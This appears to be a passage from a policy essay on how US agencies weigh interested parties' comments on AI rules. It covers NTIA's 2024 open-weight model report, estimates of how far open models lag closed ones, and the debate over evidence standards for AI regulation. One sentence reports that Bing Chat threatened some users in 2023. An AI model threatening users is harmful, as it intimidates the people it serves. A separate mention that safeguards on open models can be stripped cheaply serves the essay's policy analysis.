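The agency should also list what the calculation leaves out. Developers would pay the cost, while the damage would fall mostly on other people. One $2 billion disaster may be worse for a country than the same loss spread over 20 years. Some harms, such as a wrongful arrest, have no agreed price, and reporting them separately in their own units is more honest than inventing one.

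### What a court expects

If the agency goes ahead, the developers can sue. The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't stop an agency from giving less weight to a comment because its author has a stake in the outcome. But the agency can't dismiss a comment for that reason alone, because it must respond to the point the comment makes, and nearly everyone who files a detailed comment wants something. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court said that an agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation for its action.

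An agency can best defend setting aside the developers' $30 million estimate by explaining that the survey gave no hours or wages, that it appeared to count work firms already do, and that the agency asked for the missing details and did not receive them. Saying only that developers supplied the estimate would be a weak defence. The agency can cite the developers' financial stake as its reason for asking, and the missing data as its reason for relying on another figure. It also has to be consistent, because a court could call it arbitrary to question the developers' survey but accept, without a similar check, an estimate from a company that sells reporting software.

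Asking for data helps an agency even when nobody replies. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Federal Communications Commission's decision to loosen its limits on media ownership. The Commission had repeatedly asked for evidence about how this would affect women and minority owners, and had received little. The Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't generally require agencies to commission their own studies. An agency can also announce in the proposal which figure it will use if no one sends better data, which gives developers with good records a reason to submit them.

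In *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008), a federal appeals court faulted the Commission for hiding parts of staff studies it had relied on, because the public couldn't comment on them. If an agency based its decision on a developer's confidential cost records, it would need to publish at least a summary that others could challenge.

### How NTIA weighed the comments on open models

Real agencies rarely have numbers this clear, and NTIA had almost none when it studied open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required the Commerce Department to consult the public and report on the risks and benefits of these models. NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) opened the consultation that February. Because it was a request for comment, NTIA did not have to respond to the comments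 it received.

NTIA counted 332 comments for its report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) and said it had based its findings "in large part on this feedback". It also held two public events and used published research. The endnotes quote many commenters by name, so a reader can trace some of the report's judgements to them.

NTIA's central choice was to consider only marginal risk, meaning the extra risk that comes from making a model's weights public. A risk had to meet three conditions:

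1. It is greater for open models than for closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's service.
2. It is greater than the risk from smaller AI models and from other technology, such as search engines.
3. It comes from future models and goes beyond the risk from models that people can already download.

The third condition exists because no government can recall files that people have already copied. But it can hide a slow increase in total risk if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last and so adds little marginal risk. NTIA warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to release an unsafe open model, but it didn't say how to keep track of the total.

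NTIA wrote that commenters generally agreed with the marginal-risk test, and its endnote quotes 17 of them. At least seven were companies or trade associations, including Meta, Databricks, Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, the Business Software Alliance and the US Chamber of Commerce. Meta and Databricks release open models, and the test suits them because it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants restrictions.

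The endorsement is more convincing because the other supporters include the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which worries about engineered diseases and has no models to sell. But the supporters weren't fully independent of each other. The Johns Hopkins center credited the idea to an academic paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, which NTIA also cited. The test is a sensible way to ask the question, even though Meta favors it. Still, a method that commenters with a financial stake prefer can shape the answer before anyone looks at the evidence.

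The table sorts NTIA's main judgements by what supported them.

| Judgement | Support from comments | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| Use the marginal-risk test | 17 quoted comments, at least seven from industry | Kapoor and colleagues' paper |
| Developers can't take back released weights | Partnership on AI, Hugging Face | Follows from how files spread |
| Users can strip out safeguards cheaply | Little needed | An experiment that did it for under $200 |
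| Open models match closed ones within months or years | Conflicting estimates, several from open-model developers | None cited for the estimate |
| The extra risk of biological weapons is unclear | Johns Hopkins, on a DNA model | A RAND experiment |
| No current model helps weapon-makers more than the internet does | None cited | None cited |

The RAND experiment is the best independent evidence in the table. Christopher Mouton and colleagues had teams plan biological attacks with and without a language model and found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. The models dated from 2023, so the result was already becoming outdated when NTIA cited it and provides almost no evidence about today's models.

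One concrete fact added a lot to the Johns Hopkins comment. Evo, a model that works with DNA, came out in early 2024. According to the comment, someone had retrained it within a month on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. Anyone could check this, and it supported the point that the original developer can't control what an open model learns later.

The last row is the weakest. NTIA wrote flatly that no current model offered more help on these tasks than information already on the internet. Its endnote to that sentence cites no supporting study, only a counterexample, Google's protein-folding system AlphaFold. Two paragraphs earlier, NTIA had called the same comparison unclear.

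### How far open models lag behind

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones deserve a closer look because NTIA's policy depended on them. NTIA called this lag a "policymaking runway". If a closed model shows a dangerous ability, the government has until open models catch up to respond.

The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for regulation, estimated the gap at about 18 months. Unlearn.AI, a company, said it was six months to a year. Stability AI, which releases open models, reported that the gap had shrunk from about 28 months to about eight. Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face said that nobody could give a reliable general figure.

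A reader can't easily correct these figures for commenters' financial interests, because it is hard to tell in which direction those interests bias them. An open-model company gains customers by claiming to be close behind the leaders. A short gap also supports the argument that restrictions would come too late to work, but it could alarm a regulator into acting sooner. Center for Security and Emerging Technology staff suggested asking the developers directly, but acknowledged that the developers might refuse.

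A better measurement came in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). That is shorter than nearly every figure commenters gave in 2024, but it doesn't prove them wrong, because it covers only one kind of ability and the gap may have narrowed since then. It does show that the lag now leaves regulators little time, since drafting a federal rule and taking comments on it commonly takes more than a year.

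### Monitoring instead of restricting

NTIA concluded that the evidence was too limited either to justify restricting open models or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a threshold was crossed.

An appendix gives a sample grid for the risk that AI helps someone make a weapon. One axis is how much training the person would need, from a doctorate down to none, and the other is how hard the materials are to get. Each box lists possible responses. For instance, if someone with a specialised master's degree could make the weapon using materials from an unregulated supplier, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. NTIA stressed that the grid was only a template. The advantage of such a grid is that officials would decide what evidence should change their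 minds before any interested party had a model to defend.

NTIA admitted that the government lacked the staff and tools to do this for many of the risks. It also set no dates and gave no agency the job.

Another argument against restriction was that it would prevent only part of the harm. NTIA noted that the risks would continue if other countries kept releasing models. That argument is stronger now because, as Hedlin writes, most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. A purely American restriction would therefore prevent less in 2026 than it would have in 2024.

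### What has happened to the policy since

The advice not to restrict open models has outlasted the administration that asked for it. NTIA (2024) presented it as support for making powerful models widely available. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, and the AI Action Plan that July also encouraged open models. By late July 2026 the US had no blanket ban on Chinese open-weight models, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026).

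In August 2026 the White House finished its voluntary scheme for testing the cyber abilities of new models before release. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that American open-weight models were exempt and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* offers two likely reasons, neither of which the White House has confirmed: users can remove any safeguards a review approves, and the administration wants American companies to compete with China's open models.

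Support for openness has limits, though. The administration's August list of 15 technologies critical to national security leaves out open-weight AI (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). On December 2, the Business Software Alliance was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The Alliance had told NTIA in 2024 that specific policies should wait until people understood the marginal risk better.

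Monitoring has fared worse than openness. NTIA wanted the government to test closed models partly because they show what open models will be able to do later, so a review limited to closed models could still serve that purpose. Outsiders can't tell whether it does, because they can't read the framework. The best-known recent measurement of the gap between closed and open models came from a British institute.

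### How much evidence should a rule need?

NTIA's conclusion that the evidence was insufficient could support very different policies, depending on who has to produce the missing evidence. Researchers have argued over this since at least 2024, when Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that such a standard can delay the rules that would produce evidence. They distinguish rules that limit what developers may do from rules that require developers to document and report what they are doing, and think a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt the second kind.

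They give several reasons why existing evidence understates some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report on why. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Testing whether a model insults a group of people is easy, but detecting subtle bias in how it describes them is much harder.

A clean record can also mislead. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. At the 95% confidence level, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

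Their comparison with tobacco is less convincing. They print three unlabelled statements, from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony on smoking, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing a California AI bill, and ask readers to guess which is which. The statements sound alike, but people who call evidence weak are sometimes right, and we mostly remember the cases where they were wrong.

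Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta and a co-founder of Databricks, had industry ties it didn't disclose. The article was later updated with a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Readers would want to know that some of the people asking for more evidence before regulation might be subject to it. But the omission doesn't refute the article's argument, and by Casper and colleagues' own count, most of the authors had no such ties.

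The two sides have since moved closer together. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in Science in 2025 by Bommasani and 19 co-authors, argues that policy should speed up the production of evidence as well as follow it. Few people on either side now object to collecting more information, but the two sides still differ over how much proof a costly restriction needs.

### What a high bar and a low bar cost

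The invented reporting rule shows why a high standard of proof favours whoever holds the data. Suppose the agency demands public, repeatable proof that reporting would prevent more than 8% of the damage, which is the break-even point at the lower cost. That proof would have to come from failure records that only developers have, and they have no reason to publish records that would help the rule pass. The rule would then fail for lack of evidence that reporting would have provided.

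A trial could help settle the disputed figures, but with even odds on each, one trial year would cost $8 million on average. If the trial settled both, the agency would keep the rule only in the one case where its benefits exceed its costs. That would be worth $3 million a year on average, so the trial would pay for itself in about three years. A single year would more plausibly settle only the cost, since a failure this large is expected once in 20 years. The trial would then take more than five years to pay for itself, and by that time AI systems may have changed enough to make the result obsolete. Casper and colleagues' argument therefore works best for reporting rules that are cheap to try.

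A low bar has drawbacks too. If the agency adopted the rule based on the independent figures and the developers were right, the rule would waste $28 million a year. A low bar also helps anyone who wants a rule for commercial reasons, such as a large developer that can afford paperwork its rivals can't. And banning the release of some models could reduce the evidence available, as NTIA argued, because outside researchers learn a great deal by studying models they can download.

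The standard can depend on what a rule costs. The next table shows how likely a $2 billion harm would have to be each year for each of three rules to break even. The third rule's figures are invented too.

| Rule | Yearly cost | Share prevented | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting, at the independent cost | $8 million | 20% | 2% |
| Reporting, at the developers' cost | $30 million | 20% | 7.5% |
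| Ban on releasing some models | $400 million | 50% | 40% |

An agency could reasonably require reports based on a few good arguments and still demand much stronger evidence for the ban. This approach is close to what Bommasani and colleagues mean by committal policies, and it includes most of the reporting rules that Casper and colleagues want.

### The Gold Standard Science order

President Biden also told federal agencies in a 2021 memorandum to use the best available science and data, as Tran and colleagues recount, but the Trump administration withdrew it. In May 2025 the White House's *Restoring Gold Standard Science* set nine criteria for government science, including reproducibility, unbiased peer review and freedom from conflicts of interest. It requires employees to be open about uncertainty and to weigh each piece of evidence by its quality and relevance.

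Read strictly, the conflict-of-interest criterion would count against a developer's tests of its own models. But the order's minimum list of factors for weighing evidence covers study design, fitness for purpose, replicability, peer review, and the transparency and reliability of data. It omits funding, so an agency could satisfy the list without asking who paid for a study.

The order also tells agencies to publish the data and models behind influential findings, except where they must protect confidential business information. This exception matters for AI because a company's confidential test results could influence a decision that nobody outside could reproduce, while a nonprofit's public study would face full scrutiny.

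A third provision discourages agencies from relying on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions unless the law requires them or they are otherwise pertinent. The order gives the example of the National Marine Fisheries Service, which based its protection of right whales on a worst-case projection that it thought was very likely wrong. The decision could have hurt Maine's lobster fishery financially, and a federal appeals court overturned it. For an AI harm that has never happened, though, nobody can use past records to show whether an estimated 5% yearly chance is cautious or realistic. A developer could call the estimate overly precautionary, and the agency would have to defend it with expert judgement.

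The order binds staff but gives no one a right to sue under it. In national security matters, the head of the agency decides how far it applies. Both binding AI proceedings still open for comment are national security matters.

### New advice on processing comments

ACUS, the agency that advises others on procedure, is now studying how agencies handle comments. According to Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026), it began looking for consultants in April 2026. The project covers how agencies receive, publish, analyse and respond to comments, and how they use contractors and AI tools to do so. On October 26 ACUS asked for public comments in a notice that Marcum and Paine link to.

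The project description doesn't mention commenters' financial interests, so anyone who wants advice on disclosing those interests or on weighing claims from commenters who have them would have to raise the issue. Companies that sell comment-analysis software have a stake in what the project concludes about AI tools, and ACUS will have to decide how much weight to give their letters.

ACUS will pay its consultants no more than $25,000 in total to write a report and work with a committee on recommendations. The full membership will consider these in December 2027 or June 2028.
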